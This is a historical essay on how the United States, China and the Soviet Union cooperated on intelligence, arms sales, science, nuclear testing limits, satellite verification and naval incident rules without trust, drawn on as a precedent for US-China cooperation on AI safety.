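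Nixon was already interested in China before the clashes. He had ordered a review of China policy on 5 February, a month before the fighting at Zhenbao. China had good reason to fear the Soviet Union, but according to the State Department's historians, few American officials expected a major war between the two countries, and by early 1971 Washington was trying to exaggerate the Soviet threat to China in order to bring Beijing closer.

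For two years, the governments communicated largely through actions. Nixon eased restrictions on trade and travel, cut back reconnaissance flights over the Chinese mainland, and in September 1969 ended the American naval patrol of the Taiwan Strait. China released two detained Americans and later invited an American table-tennis team. These were small steps of the kind Schelling recommends, and either side could have stopped after any of them. They still needed some explaining, and two months after the patrol ended, Kissinger approved a plan to make sure Chinese officials understood the significance of its withdrawal.

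Messages through Pakistan led to Kissinger's secret visit to Beijing on 9–11 July 1971, and Nixon followed in February 1972.

### What they wrote down and what they left out

Nixon's visit ended with the Shanghai Communiqué (University of Maryland, *Joint Communique between the United States and China*, 1972). The two governments declared that neither should seek "hegemony" in the Asia-Pacific region and that each opposed any other country's efforts to establish it, which PBS notes was a thinly veiled reference to the Soviet Union. In the next clause, however, they stated that neither was prepared to enter into "agreements or understandings with the other directed at other states".

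They already had such an understanding. On the second day of the visit, Kissinger had briefed the Chinese general Ye Jianying on the Soviet military, using secret CIA information that included the explosive yield of individual warheads. He had also been telling Chinese diplomats about American arms control talks with Moscow since before his first trip. In August 1971, he wrote to Nixon that keeping the Chinese informed gave them "an additional stake in nurturing our new relationship".

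The two sides wrote down their disagreement over Taiwan. China called the island a province and its "liberation" an internal matter. The United States acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the strait held that there was one China, said it did not challenge this position, and affirmed its interest in a peaceful settlement. It said its ultimate objective was to withdraw all its forces from Taiwan, but set no date.

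Nixon went further in private. He repeated Kissinger's promise that the two-thirds of American troops on Taiwan who were there because of the war in Southeast Asia could leave as that war was resolved. He also warned the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, that if the communiqué said too much, Nixon's domestic opponents could stop him from delivering. Zhou answered that China had let the Taiwan question wait for 22 years and could wait longer.

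A year later, Kissinger wrote in *My Trip to China*, a memorandum to Nixon on his visit of February 1973, that the two countries had become "tacit allies". "Allies" was a loose term, since no treaty obliged either country to defend the other and much of the arrangement consisted of spoken promises. Kissinger told the Chinese that the United States would consider aggression against China as involving its own security, and they had to decide for themselves how much to rely on that assurance.

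Mao was not convinced. He suggested that Washington might want the Soviet Union bogged down in a war with China for a few years, after which the Americans could "poke a finger" in Moscow's back. Kissinger spent much of the next day arguing that a Soviet victory over China would leave the United States isolated and the next target, and that even a stalemate could have unpredictable results. He told Nixon he was not sure he had removed the suspicion, but he thought the Chinese would stay with the United States anyway because they had "nowhere else to go in the short term". Kissinger himself had told Nixon before the 1972 trip that the Chinese were as dangerous as the Russians, and in the long run more dangerous.

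So the common enemy gave the two governments some of the assurance that trust or a treaty might otherwise have provided. The Chinese government could doubt American motives and still expect Washington to prefer a China that could hold off the Soviet army.

Normalisation also left the main dispute, over Taiwan, unresolved. On 15 December 1978, the two governments announced that they would establish diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979. Washington agreed to end its defence treaty with Taiwan and withdraw its remaining troops, but it planned to keep selling Taiwan weapons after a one-year pause. Deng Xiaoping, by then China's leader, objected to the sales but went ahead with normalisation. In a further communiqué in August 1982, the United States said that it intended to reduce the sales gradually, again with no end date. In a secret memorandum written the same day, President Ronald Reagan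 made any reduction depend on China's commitment to a peaceful solution. Both sides could therefore claim to have kept their position, which suited them while they both opposed the Soviet Union.

### What the cooperation consisted of

The most valuable project was a pair of electronic listening stations in Xinjiang, near two Soviet missile-test sites. The United States needed them because the Iranian revolution had closed two similar posts in northern Iran in early 1979. The stations collected data on the accuracy of new Soviet missiles and the number of warheads they carried, according to U.S. News & World Report's *Spying on Russia, with China's Help* (1981). American officials also wanted such data to check whether Moscow was keeping its arms control agreements.

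Jane Perlez reported in NPR Illinois' *Shared secrets* (2022) that China would not commit to the stations until the United States recognised it. Deng visited Washington three weeks after recognition took effect, and on his last night there he met the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, at the agency's headquarters. They agreed on the project in about 45 minutes. The CIA still wanted confirmation, which it got that April when a delegation of senators, including Joe Biden, met Deng in Beijing. U.S. News & World Report, writing before the meeting with Turner was public, dated Deng's offer to the senators' visit.

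Each partner supplied something the other lacked. China had mountains close to the test sites, and the United States had the antennas, radar and computers. American technicians installed the equipment and trained Chinese crews to run it, and both countries received the data. Either country could have stopped the project, but it would have lost access to the information or the equipment.

When American newspapers revealed the stations in June 1981, officials feared that the embarrassment would make China close them, according to an Associated Press report in The Michigan Daily (1981). China kept them open. While the Soviet threat lasted, the partnership survived both this exposure and the dispute in 1981 and 1982 over arms for Taiwan, the most sensitive issue between the two governments. Perlez describes about a decade of successful cooperation.

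Arms sales developed more slowly. Under President Jimmy Carter, the United States began to allow exports of non-lethal military equipment. In June 1981 Reagan's Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, said in Beijing that the United States would consider selling weapons too, and in 1984 Reagan made China eligible for government-to-government sales. The largest programme, worth about $550 million, was to fit new radar and navigation equipment to Chinese F-8 fighters. Others covered anti-submarine torpedoes, radars for locating enemy artillery, and machinery for making shells. China also bought 24 helicopters directly from Sikorsky.

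American critics of these ties described the policy behind them as playing the "China card", or building up China to gain leverage over Moscow. By the end of 1981, the Congressional Research Service (1981) judged that American policy had moved closer to military and strategic alignment with China.

Peng (2020), in *Deng Xiaoping and Jimmy Carter*, a doctoral thesis that draws on American, European, Chinese, Taiwanese and Russian sources, argues that Deng began anti-Soviet cooperation chiefly to obtain Western military and dual-use technology. On this view, he used the rising tension between the superpowers to get what China needed to modernise its army and gain an advantage over Taiwan. Vogel (2013), in *Deng Xiaoping and the Transformation of China*, writes that when Deng took charge of foreign policy in 1977, his two overriding concerns were defending China against the Soviet Union and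 Vietnam and getting foreign help with modernisation.

The difference matters once the common enemy is gone. If Deng mainly wanted protection, his interest in the United States should have fallen with the Soviet threat. It should have lasted if he mainly wanted technology, though Washington would have lost its reason to supply him. Later events fit Peng's account of Deng better. China kept seeking American technology long after it stopped fearing a Soviet invasion, and the United States increasingly treated this as a threat.

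The Science and Technology Agreement, which Carter and Deng signed on 31 January 1979, had the least to do with the Soviet Union. VOA lists agriculture, energy, space, health, the environment, earth sciences, engineering and scholarly exchange among the fields it covered. The agreement helped build a relationship that both sides valued partly for its effect on Moscow, but a joint study of crops or earthquakes was as useful to the researchers after the Cold War as during it.

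### What became of each strand

President George H. W. Bush suspended arms sales to China on 5 June 1989, the day after the army took Tiananmen Square, and Congress put the suspension into law in early 1990. China dropped the F-8 project that year, as costs rose. In December 1992 Bush closed the remaining government-to-government programmes without resuming them, according to Shirley Kan's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, a history for Congress. The United States has not sold China weapons on that scale since.

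Intelligence cooperation lasted longer. *Intelligence Ties Endure Despite U.S.-China Strain* (Lardner and Smith, 1989), published in The Washington Post three weeks after the killings, reported that it was continuing. The records of the Xinjiang stations remain secret, so it is unclear when the stations closed or whether they outlasted the Soviet Union.

By the late 1990s, American intelligence agencies were learning about Chinese rockets from American aerospace companies that did business with China's rocket programme. Diamond (1998), in *Cos. Helped CIA Gather China Data*, described three years of steady reporting from these companies. Meanwhile, Washington was investigating whether the same companies had helped China gain missile technology. About fifteen years after they had monitored Soviet missiles together, the two countries were monitoring each other with suspicion.

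American nuclear weapons scientists had visited Chinese institutes since around 1980, but these contacts took on a new purpose in the mid-1990s, when the laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia began a formal programme with Chinese counterparts, including the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons. Nancy Prindle described the programme in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998). The scientists worked on ways to verify a ban on nuclear tests, control nuclear exports, and protect and account for nuclear material. In July 1998 they demonstrated equipment for guarding such material at an institute in Beijing.

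None of this required a common enemy, because stolen plutonium was a danger to both countries and better verification could help each government check the other. But the programme brought foreigners into contact with the people who knew each country's most closely guarded secrets.

The programme ended amid charges of spying. A House of Representatives committee under Christopher Cox published its declassified report on 25 May 1999. The Cox Report accused China of stealing classified information on seven American nuclear warheads, including every type then deployed on ballistic missiles, as well as design information for a neutron bomb. It described scientific exchanges as one of the ways China collected information. Direct exchanges between the weapons laboratories stopped that year. Some civilian work on nuclear security later resumed, but the laboratories never restored the original programme.

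The evidence for the charges was mixed. In a damage assessment completed a month earlier, American intelligence agencies had agreed that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its weapons development. They also found that China had drawn on open publications, leaks, contacts with scientists and its own research, but they could not determine how much each had contributed. In December, five specialists at Stanford University published an assessment in which they found many of the committee's conclusions poorly supported. The best-known suspect, the Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee, spent nine months in jail before prosecutors dropped 58 of 59 counts. He pleaded guilty to mishandling restricted information, not to spying, and the judge apologised for how the government had detained him.

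The committee dated Chinese nuclear espionage to at least the late 1970s, when the two countries were working together against Moscow, so the cheating began before the Soviet collapse. In 1979 Washington could accept a somewhat stronger Chinese military, and even benefit from it, because that military would face the Soviet Union. Twenty years later Washington was less willing to take the risk, because any warhead that China improved with American information might be aimed at the United States.

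### The science agreement after 2023

The Science and Technology Agreement has outlasted every other written agreement on practical cooperation that the two governments made during the Cold War. They usually renewed it every five years. In August 2023 they extended it for only six months, and in February 2024 for another six, as the South China Morning Post reported. It then lapsed until 13 December 2024, when officials signed a new version in Beijing that applied retroactively from 27 August.

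*The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes three key changes to the agreement, all of which the United States sought. The most important radically narrowed its scope. The new version covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies, according to McKenzie (2024), in *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*. The US government's list of those technologies includes AI. Other provisions cover researcher safety, dispute settlement and reciprocal access to data.

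The American case for keeping the agreement has also changed as China has become a competitor. In 1979 the agreement mainly gave China, then the poorer country, access to American laboratories. China IPR's *The revised US China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025) judges that it has probably benefited China more, but argues that the United States can now gain from working with a country that leads in several fields. CSIS adds that without the agreement, Washington could miss developments in Chinese science.

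The agreement's five-year term runs to August 2029. In May 2026, ECNS's *Shifting tech landscape* (2026), an article from a Chinese state news service, still described it as a framework for work in areas such as public health, environmental science and disaster prevention. But most of the exchanges in the article were seminars, student visits and unofficial dialogues, and it described no major new project under the agreement. Two months later, the headline of China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026) showed that access to American research remained a Chinese grievance. The agreement is in force, but there is more evidence that the governments have renewed it than that they are using it much.

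### Did the loss of the enemy cause the break?

Cooperation between the United States and China did not simply follow the Soviet threat. If it had, it should have begun to shrink in 1982. At a Communist Party congress that September, Chinese leaders announced an independent foreign policy that would not tie China to any great power, and talks with Moscow followed in October.

| Strand | After China's turn in 1982 | After June 1989 | After the Soviet collapse in 1991 |
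|---|---|---|---|
| Arms sales | Grew | Suspended | Closed out in 1992 |
| Intelligence ties | Continued | Continued at first | End date unclear |
| Science agreement | Continued | Continued | Renewed, then narrowed in 2024 |
| Formal exchanges between weapons laboratories | None | None | Began in the mid-1990s, ended in 1999 |
| Trade in goods | Grew | Grew | More than quadrupled by 2000 |

The United States made its main arms deals with China after 1982, so China's declaration of an independent foreign policy did little harm to their cooperation. One reason is that the Soviet threat had changed less than the rhetoric. Soviet troops remained along China's border and in Afghanistan, and Moscow supported Vietnam's occupation of Cambodia. But in a paper from about 1985, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, warned that the thaw between China and the Soviet Union would free Soviet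 divisions from the Chinese border and make China more likely to stay neutral in a conflict between the superpowers. It advised the Reagan administration to sell China fewer advanced weapons and emphasize trade, science and education.

By early 1989 the threat that the United States and China shared was fading quickly. In February, before Bush visited Beijing, the American ambassador recommended seeking assurances that China's talks with Moscow would not undercut American interests, according to the National Security Archive's *New Documents Reveal U.S. Perceptions*. On 9 May, the CIA's *Sino-Soviet Relations* (1989) predicted that Mikhail Gorbachev's visit to Beijing the following week would formally end three decades of estrangement between China and the Soviet Union. The agency thought the summit gave China an unprecedented chance to reduce the Soviet military threat and gain leverage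 over Washington.

Gorbachev left on 18 May, and the army moved on the protesters on the night of 3 June. Bush would have had to respond to the killings whatever the state of Chinese-Soviet relations, because television had carried the protests around the world and Congress wanted sanctions. The suspension came two and a half years before the Soviet collapse, so the collapse cannot have caused it.

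But repression had not prevented cooperation before. Nixon went to Beijing during the Cultural Revolution, a decade of political violence that killed far more people than the army did in June 1989, and his government shared secrets with Mao's. The United States reacted differently in 1989 partly because Americans had seen little of the earlier violence. The weaker Soviet threat was probably another reason, because an American president had less to lose by punishing China in 1989 than in 1972 or 1979.

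Bush was reluctant to punish China, and in July 1989 he secretly sent his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, to Beijing to preserve the relationship. Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the Renewed U.S. Contact with China* defended his diplomacy on the ground that the Soviet Union remained a military threat, but conceded that it was no longer correct to talk of playing the China card. In December 1990, *The Case for Cautiously Resuming Washington-Beijing Military Ties* (Brick, 1990) argued for a limited return to military contacts. Two years later the Soviet Union was gone, and Bush closed out the arms programmes. If a hostile Soviet army had still been on China's border, he would have had a strong reason to revive them.

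Taiwan is better evidence than Tiananmen that losing a common enemy mattered. In January 1982, when Reagan wanted Chinese help against Moscow, he refused to sell Taiwan an advanced fighter. In September 1992, Bush agreed to sell it 150 F-16s. He had reasons unrelated to the end of the alliance: he was campaigning for re-election and announced the sale at the Texas factory that built the planes, and China had begun buying modern fighters from Russia. But he also no longer had to worry that the sale would lose him a Cold War partner. The Taiwan question, which both sides had agreed to postpone, became dangerous again. In 1995 and 1996, China fired missiles into waters near the island, and President Bill Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area.

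In *War politics and 10 million girls*, Robert Keatley introduces a transcript of one of Kissinger's talks with Mao. He writes that common concerns about Moscow had made the two sides willing to overlook other differences, and that the Soviet collapse removed this bond and helps explain the cooler relations that followed. The loss of the common enemy explains the date of the break poorly, but it explains quite well why military ties did not recover and why old disputes became harder to set aside.

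### How far trade took its place

Trade gave the two countries a different reason to maintain relations. Their trade in goods was about $18 billion in 1989, $25 billion in 1991 and $116 billion in 2000, according to the US Census Bureau. American law required China's normal tariff treatment to be renewed every year, which gave Congress a chance to link it to other disputes. In 1993 Clinton made the next renewal depend on progress on human rights. A year later, despite little progress and under strong pressure from American business, he renewed it and dropped the condition.

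Trade and security cooperation both came under strain in the spring of 1999. On 7 May, American aircraft on a NATO mission bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, and the Cox Report came out eighteen days later. The exchanges between the weapons laboratories ended. But press accounts in Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 03 June, 1999* (1999) show that by 3 June Clinton was seeking to renew China's trade status. Congress voted in 2000 to make that status permanent once China joined the World Trade Organization, which it did in December 2001.

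So trade replaced the Soviet Union as the main reason for both governments to contain their quarrels, but not as a reason to share secrets or sell weapons. In terms of the repeated game, trade gave both governments more to lose from a general break. It raised the reward for a particular kind of security cooperation only if a government was willing to risk the trade over it, and Clinton's retreat in 1994 suggested that Washington was not. Trade also made China richer and better able to compete with the United States.

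By 2018 trade was one of the main disputes between the two countries. The first Trump administration imposed tariffs on Chinese goods that year, partly over its accusation that China forced American companies to hand over technology. The two governments still renewed the science agreement in full that year.

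## American and Soviet nuclear restraint without a common enemy

Fear of the Soviet Union brought the United States and China together. The United States and the Soviet Union had no such common enemy for most of the Cold War, and each saw the other as its main enemy. Yet they stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years without a treaty, tolerated each other's spy satellites and agreed on rules for warships that met at sea. They did share the danger of a war with each other. If that danger was enough to restrain them, the United States and China could also cooperate on AI safety without a common enemy. A sceptic would reply that the superpowers gave up only what neither much wanted.

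### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. In 1954, fallout from an American test a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb reached a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to the death of one of its crew. Protest spread around the world. President Dwight Eisenhower was personally interested in stopping the tests and also thought accepting a moratorium would embarrass Moscow.

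The Soviet Union was the first to announce a halt to its nuclear tests, at the end of March 1958. It had just finished a series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one. That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect tests from a distance. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Talks on a permanent ban would open on 31 October.

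The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all rushed through more nuclear tests before their 1958 moratorium. Moscow said the West had forced it to resume testing, Time reported that autumn. By early November all three had stopped, without a treaty or inspectors.

In 1959 Eisenhower extended the American halt in nuclear testing by two months, overruling the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, Time reported. At the end of the year he declared the United States free to test again but promised to announce any resumption in advance. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his country would not test unless the Western powers did. Those two statements were the basis for the moratorium during its last twenty months.

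The Geneva talks came close to a treaty in the spring of 1960. The negotiators agreed to ban all tests except small underground ones, which their countries would suspend for a time. They still had to settle how long the suspension would last and how many inspections each country would accept. Then, on 1 May, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and hopes of settling both points at a summit in Paris that month disappeared.

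Moscow announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on that evening, American intelligence had warned the White House beforehand, and Washington published a reply about two hours after the announcement. The first Soviet test followed on 1 September. East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall less than three weeks earlier, and Khrushchev blamed Western threats of war over Germany for his decision. According to Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*, a retelling of that week's news, he said that testing could end only if the West accepted a German peace treaty and complete disarmament. Tying a test ban to these demands made agreement impossible.

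Herbert Scoville, an American intelligence official, estimated that the Soviet Union had been organising the test series since the spring and working hard on new designs since 1958, according to a discussion recorded in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*.

Anyone with the right instruments could detect the first explosion, but the United States was not ready to respond in kind. President John F. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, according to a chronology published by the human rights group ICAAD, and they began in the middle of the month. American tests in the atmosphere did not resume until the following spring. The United States therefore took about two weeks to respond in a limited way and nearly eight months to respond fully. Some of the delay was political. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, doubted that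 the United States had to respond in kind, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, and Kennedy needed his permission to use Christmas Island in the Pacific.

Whether the Soviet Union cheated is debatable. It had no legal duty to refrain from testing, and it announced the resumption before the first explosion. But it had prepared in secret while its diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva, and it gained a head start. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

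### From the Cuban crisis to the 1963 treaty

In October 1962, the Soviet deployment of nuclear missiles in Cuba brought the superpowers close to war. By the end of that year, Khrushchev was offering two or three inspections a year on Soviet soil. The United States had once wanted 20 but came down to seven, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six.

The remaining difference had a large effect on the chance of catching a cheat. American officials had based the figure of 20 on inspecting a fifth of the unidentified tremors in Soviet territory, which implies about 100 tremors a year. If ten of those were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, 20 inspections would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one test. Seven would have a 53 per cent chance, and three a 27 per cent chance. Real inspectors would have done better by going to the most suspicious sites first.

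Khrushchev objected to inspection because the inspectors, he wrote in his memoirs, "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* gives the same explanation, that inspectors might have exposed how much Moscow had exaggerated the number of weapons it could deliver.

The governments avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving underground tests out of the ban. In a speech in June 1963, Kennedy promised that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere, and Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. On 5 August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

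Washington had proposed much the same limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, so the terms alone do not explain why Moscow changed its mind. The obvious cause is the Cuban crisis, which made the danger of war much more vivid to both leaders. But Khrushchev was also quarrelling with Mao, whose government was working on a bomb and opposed the treaty. Averell Harriman, Kennedy's negotiator, believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China, as did Chinese leaders. China was therefore part of the background even to this agreement between enemies, although Khrushchev did not respond when the Americans hinted at joint action against the Chinese programme.

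The treaty restricted testing less than the moratorium had. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it only after the White House accepted their conditions on further testing, and underground tests became routine. *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (Podvig, 2011) puts the Soviet total at 715 tests between 1949 and 1990, most of which came after the treaty. But neither country has tested in the atmosphere since 1962, and the treaty's narrower commitment has lasted more than six decades, compared with less than three years for the moratorium.

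### The production cuts of 1964

Early in 1964, President Lyndon Johnson tried to get the Soviet Union to cut its production of fissile material, the enriched uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons, without negotiating a treaty. He had already announced American reductions in January, and he wrote privately to Khrushchev about doing more. He also suggested that the United States might accept inspection of plants it closed. Khrushchev ignored the suggestion in his reply. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, said his government's traditional policy was "no inspection without actual disarmament", according to source notes in the U.S. State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

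On 20 April both leaders announced cuts, and Britain joined them. Johnson said American output of plutonium would fall by 20 per cent and of enriched uranium by 40 per cent, including earlier reductions, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on his speech. The Soviet Union promised to stop building two large plutonium reactors and to produce less uranium for weapons.

In *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, Khrushchev called the method "mutual example". He reserved the right to decide the size of the Soviet cut himself and told Johnson that this was "not a disarmament measure", but he suggested using the same approach for foreign troops in Germany. The two governments had already used it a few months earlier, when each announced a smaller military budget.

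The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, in its internal history of the Johnson years, doubted that the Soviet Union kept its promise about the reactors. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union finished building its plutonium reactors at Seversk, in Siberia, in 1965, so work there was probably still under way when Khrushchev made the promise. But Podvig does not say which two reactors the promise covered, so his account supports the doubt without settling it. In 1964 the Soviet Union also began to introduce gas centrifuges for enriching uranium, and it made highly enriched uranium until 1988.

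American intelligence could not have caught a modest breach. In 1968 the Joint Chiefs said they could detect large production plants with high confidence but could not accurately determine the type and rate of production (U.S. State Department, *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense Clifford*). Schelling distinguished differences in kind from differences of degree. A country either sets off a bomb in the atmosphere or it doesn't, but a cut in production is a matter of degree, and only the producer knows its size.

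The cuts also required little sacrifice. Johnson told reporters that the United States had been producing "unneeded nuclear materials". In January he had made a more demanding offer to close more American plants if the Soviet Union shut its own, plant by plant, "with inspection on both sides". Moscow rejected a verified end to production because it might reveal the size of its stockpile, which was much smaller than the American one. The Joint Chiefs warned that ending production might stop being an advantage once the Soviet Union began to catch up. Each military judged the proposal by whether its own country was ahead. National Security Archive (2010) noted that Eisenhower first proposed such a ban in 1956 and that Barack Obama was still pursuing the idea more than half a century later.

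### How spy satellites became part of the treaties

The Soviet Union had long refused to let Americans observe its forces. In 1955, Eisenhower proposed that each country allow the other to photograph it from the air, and Soviet leaders dismissed the idea as spying. In August 1960, three months after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, the United States recovered its first film from a spy satellite.

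Soviet diplomats also called satellite photography illegal, and in 1962 they proposed a ban. But the Soviet Union had weakened its own case in 1957, when it sent Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, over other countries without asking them. It also launched a photographic satellite in 1962. In the summer of 1963, Khrushchev remarked to the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, that both sides could now photograph each other from space, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Soviet diplomats dropped their demand for a ban that autumn.

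The United States and the Soviet Union tolerated each other's reconnaissance satellites through tacit bargaining of the kind Schelling described. Each government kept its satellites officially secret, and as far as the public record shows, neither attacked the other's, although both developed weapons that could. The Soviet Union probably gave up more, because it had relied on secrecy to hide its weakness. In return, it could watch American forces, and Washington learned from its own satellites that it had less to fear. In 1967, President Johnson told an audience in Tennessee that American guesses about the number of Soviet missiles had been far off and that the United States had been building things it did not need.

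Satellites then removed the main obstacle to limits on missiles, which was the need for inspections. In 1964, Johnson had proposed a freeze on the number of strategic missiles and bombers, verified by inspections. The Soviet delegate in Geneva, Semyon Tsarapkin, complained about the inspections and hinted in private that something might be possible without them. In the American government, the arms control agency was more willing than the CIA or the Defense Department to rely on intelligence alone.

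On 26 May 1972, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements that did this. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and an interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Each side would check the other's compliance with its own "national technical means", a deliberately vague term that covered satellites, radars and listening stations. Each promised not to interfere with the other's means or obstruct them through deliberate concealment, which turned the practice of the 1960s into a legal duty.

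The two governments agreed to limit missile silos and submarines, which satellites could count. A silo is a large hole that takes months to dig, and submarines have to leave their building yards in the open. Satellites could not show how many warheads each missile carried, and the agreement did not limit warheads. Both countries were learning to put several on each missile, and the number of their strategic warheads more than doubled during the 1970s.

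In 1983, American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, where its location clearly violated the ABM Treaty. Soviet officials denied the violation for years before admitting it in 1989 and agreeing to dismantle the radar, which never went into operation.

Limits on warheads required inspectors, and Moscow accepted inspectors only under Mikhail Gorbachev, first in the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and then in the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), START I inspectors made routine visits, went to suspicious sites at short notice and permanently monitored some factories, where they could check any vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. Satellites nevertheless remained the main way of monitoring.

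### The hotline and the rules at sea

During the Cuban missile crisis, a letter from Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy, and the Soviet government broadcast later messages on the radio to save time. The United States had proposed several measures in 1962 to prevent an accidental war, including advance notice of major troop movements and the exchange of military missions. The Soviet government accepted only a direct communications link, and the two countries signed a memorandum to establish it on 20 June 1963.

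The original hotline carried text by teleprinter because leaders might misunderstand each other on the telephone. The memorandum requires each government to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but it does not require either leader to send a warning, answer one or tell the truth.

The United States and the Soviet Union first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about twenty messages in six days. The hotline made intentions clearer, including hostile ones. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* off Sinai, Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate, so that the Soviet navy would not mistake them for an attack. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its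 advance in Syria, and Johnson moved American warships closer to the Syrian coast.

The two governments used the hotline again during wars in South Asia in 1971 and the Middle East in 1973, and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. In 2013 they agreed to use another existing link for warnings about cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used that link to send a message about Russian interference in the American election. No one can show that any of these messages prevented a war, and the lines work only if someone chooses to use them. But they cost little and don't require either government to give up a military advantage, which is also true of the AI incident channel agreed in 2026.

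The Incidents at Sea Agreement changed what naval officers did every day. In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships routinely shadowed and harassed each other. The American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in May 1967, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the two navies signed the agreement on 25 May 1972.

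The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement requires American and Soviet ships to stay well clear of each other and not to disrupt the other side's formations. Crews must not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships, and pilots must not simulate attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them. Each navy must give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of exercises that could endanger others. The navies also exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and met every year to discuss complaints. Officers rather than politicians ran these meetings, which took place out of public view.

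The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement seems to have worked. John Lehman, Reagan's Navy Secretary, said in the 1980s that incidents had become much less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. But Lehman was an interested party, and neither navy published a full count, so outsiders can't separate the effect of the rules from that of better relations in the 1970s. Stronger evidence is that the navies kept the agreement when relations worsened after the invasion of Afghanistan and in the early 1980s.

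The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement sets no minimum distance, does not cover submerged submarines and applies only on the high seas. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships inside waters Moscow claimed off Crimea. In April 2016, Russian jets flew within about ten metres of the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. The rules did not stop pilots whose commanders wanted to send a message.

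### After the Soviet collapse

The United States and Russia made their deepest nuclear cuts in the twenty or so years after 1991, when the danger of nuclear war seemed to recede. If fear of war had been the only reason for restraint, cooperation should have weakened in that period. The United States and the Soviet Union held more than 60,000 warheads between them in the mid-1980s. By 2026, the United States and Russia had around 4,000 each.

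In the autumn of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union returned to the method they had used in 1964. President Bush announced that he was withdrawing most American short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships, and eight days later Gorbachev announced similar steps. Both acted without a treaty or inspectors. They were responding to a shared danger, since the Soviet Union was falling apart and no one knew who would control its weapons. The United States later complained that Russia had not fully kept its side, but, as in 1964, it had no way to check.

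The older limits gradually disappeared. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences. In 2019 it left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

That left New START, which Obama and Russian president Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, as the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) explains. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation because of Western support for Ukraine, but promised to stay within the limits. For the treaty's last three years, both governments said they were keeping to the limits, but there were no inspectors to confirm it.

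In 2025, Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if Washington did the same. Trump gave no formal answer, according to Geo News' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Moscow then said neither side was bound any longer. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported that Thomas DiNanno, the American official in charge of arms control, called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026". He pointed to China's growing arsenal and to Russia's short-range weapons, which the treaty had never covered. Russia replied that any broader deal should include Britain and France.

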